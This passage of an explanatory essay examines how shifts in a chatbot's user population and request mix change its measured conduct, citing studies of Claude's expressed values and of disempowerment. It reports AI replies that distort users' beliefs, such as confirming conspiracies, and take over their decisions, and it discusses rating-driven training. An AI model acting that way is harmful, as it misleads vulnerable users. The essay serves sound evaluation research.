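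The June report also splits a difference much as Kitagawa did, but between products rather than dates. On a five-point scale of autonomy, users give Claude 0.37 points more in Claude Code, the coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for other kinds of work. About two-thirds of the gap arises because people delegate more in Claude Code even for the same kind of output, and the rest comes from the different mix of outputs. The same calculation for two dates would show how much of a change in Claude's conduct came from its users.

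### How expressed values follow the task

A new mix of requests changes the overall record only if the model behaves differently for different kinds of request. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, showed that Claude behaves this way. They took 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgment rather than mainly facts. Claude then labeled the values in each reply, counting as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence the reply. They found 3,307 different values.

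Many of these values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. The values Claude expressed also depended on the user's. When users appealed to authenticity, Claude often did too, but it responded to deception with honesty. If the share of questions about relationships doubled, we would expect healthy boundaries to come up more often in Claude's responses, but that would not show that Claude had come to care more about them.

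These labels describe single replies rather than values in the sense of stable dispositions. The study also covers only one week, so it can show how values vary between tasks but not how the overall pattern changes over time.

A follow-up from July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, tried to remove the influence of the users. It sampled 309,815 conversations equally from three models and 20 languages, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Some differences between models remained, with Opus 4.7 leaning towards caution and depth and Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth and deference. The largest leaning was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between conversations.

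Claude's warmth and rigor also varied by language. It expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigor in English and Russian. If more of Claude's users wrote in Hindi, its average reply would probably become warmer with no change to the model. This is a prediction from the figures, because Anthropic weighted each language equally and did not track the actual mix of languages over time.

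Controlling for the values people express could hide part of Claude's influence, because people may express some values late in a conversation as a result of what Claude told them earlier. The comparison also relies on four scales, including one from warmth to rigor, that together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expresses. A model could change in many other ways without its scores on these scales changing.

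### Linking users to overall conduct

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the study that comes closest to linking a shift in users to a shift in a model's overall conduct. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a government plot.

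Real usage data resemble the invented example. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 2025, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. At those rates, moving ten percentage points of traffic from software to relationships would raise the overall rate by at least 0.7 percentage points.

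Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The overall rate rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. The six riskiest topics also became more common, which by itself would have raised the overall rate. But the rates within those topics increased too, so the researchers conclude that the change in topics can't fully explain the rise.

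The rest of the rise may not have come from the model. Signs of severe stress or isolation among users also became more common, so within a group as coarse as "people asking about relationships", users in late 2025 may have been in more trouble than those a year earlier. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, and a new model alone should have produced a more sudden jump.

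The mix of rated conversations can also change while the users and their requests stay the same. As models make fewer basic mistakes, people may submit fewer complaints about broken code, and emotional conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated ones. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any single cause. They found that topics and conduct changed together, but their study doesn't show how much of the change in conduct came from the users.

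Few outside researchers could do better now. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that a handful of companies hold most data on real use, and that public collections lean towards casual conversations. In a pilot that year, Anthropic ran studies for three outside groups. According to the appendix, one sample included about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from before and after a model release, so that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could compare use in the two periods. That design suits the question well, but researchers would also need to measure how Claude behaves for each kind of request.

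### New users, practiced users and influenced users

The mix of topics can change because different people use the model, because the same people learn to use it differently, or because the model has changed what its users believe. An overall count of topics can't separate these causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The arrival of new kinds of users is well documented. The Super Bowl newcomers are one example. According to Anthropic's June report, Claude's early adopters were highly technical, while its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work.

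Existing users seem to change as well. Chatterji and colleagues found only small differences between people who had joined ChatGPT at different times. Later arrivals sent a somewhat larger share of messages unrelated to work, but the overall share rose 20 points in one year, which is hard to explain unless earlier users also changed what they asked. The evidence that people learn new ways of asking is weaker. The Decoder reports that experienced Claude users tend to collaborate with it, while newer ones are more likely to hand over a task. Practice may have taught them this, or people who already worked that way may have been more likely to join early and stay. Sharma and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that users also become more willing to confide in Claude as they get used to it.

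If a model influences its users' views, it can affect the requests it later receives. Krügel and colleagues showed experimentally that ChatGPT's advice can shift moral judgments. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. A user who still holds such a belief may well state it as fact in the next conversation. But Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see what users asked in later ones. It is still a conjecture that influenced users change a model's overall record.

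To test whether a chatbot's advice changes what people later ask, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to chatbots that give different advice and collect their requests for several months. They could then send both groups' later requests to one fixed model. If the replies to the two groups differed, the earlier advice must have changed what people asked. Under Kitagawa's formula, this effect would count as a change in the mix of requests, even though a model had caused it.

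Users can also influence the next model through their ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that people rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than the average conversation. If a provider trains on user ratings, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a change in who rates conversations can change the next model's weights, and therefore the model itself.

### Whether population drift is drift at all

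One objection is that the model has not drifted if only its users have changed. A surgeon who starts taking harder cases will lose more patients without becoming less careful. In the invented example, the chatbot would treat any request the same way in June as in January. Even on the service view, which assigns values to the whole product, the product's dispositions are the same.

The objection is right about the model's values, but the rise still matters. If the chatbot handles ten million requests a day, the new mix increases the number of uncharacteristic replies from 105,000 to 270,000 a day, and it doesn't help the people who receive them that the model is unchanged. The model was already weak in emotional conversations in January, but few people ran into the problem then. The provider may also have helped change the mix, for example by advertising to people who want someone to talk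 to.

Safety test results also depend on how people use the model. Suppose the provider releases a model only if its overall rate is below 2%. January's model passes when tested on January's requests but fails on June's. The original result was correct, but only for the mix of requests at the time. A provider can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each kind of request, so that an average dominated by coding can't mask a 6% rate in emotional conversations.

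It can also publish two overall rates of uncharacteristic replies, both starting at 1.05% in January. The rate calculated with January's mix of conversations falls to 0.75% by July, because the update improved the model. The rate calculated with each month's actual mix rises to 1.5%, because more people are using the chatbot for the conversations it handles worst.
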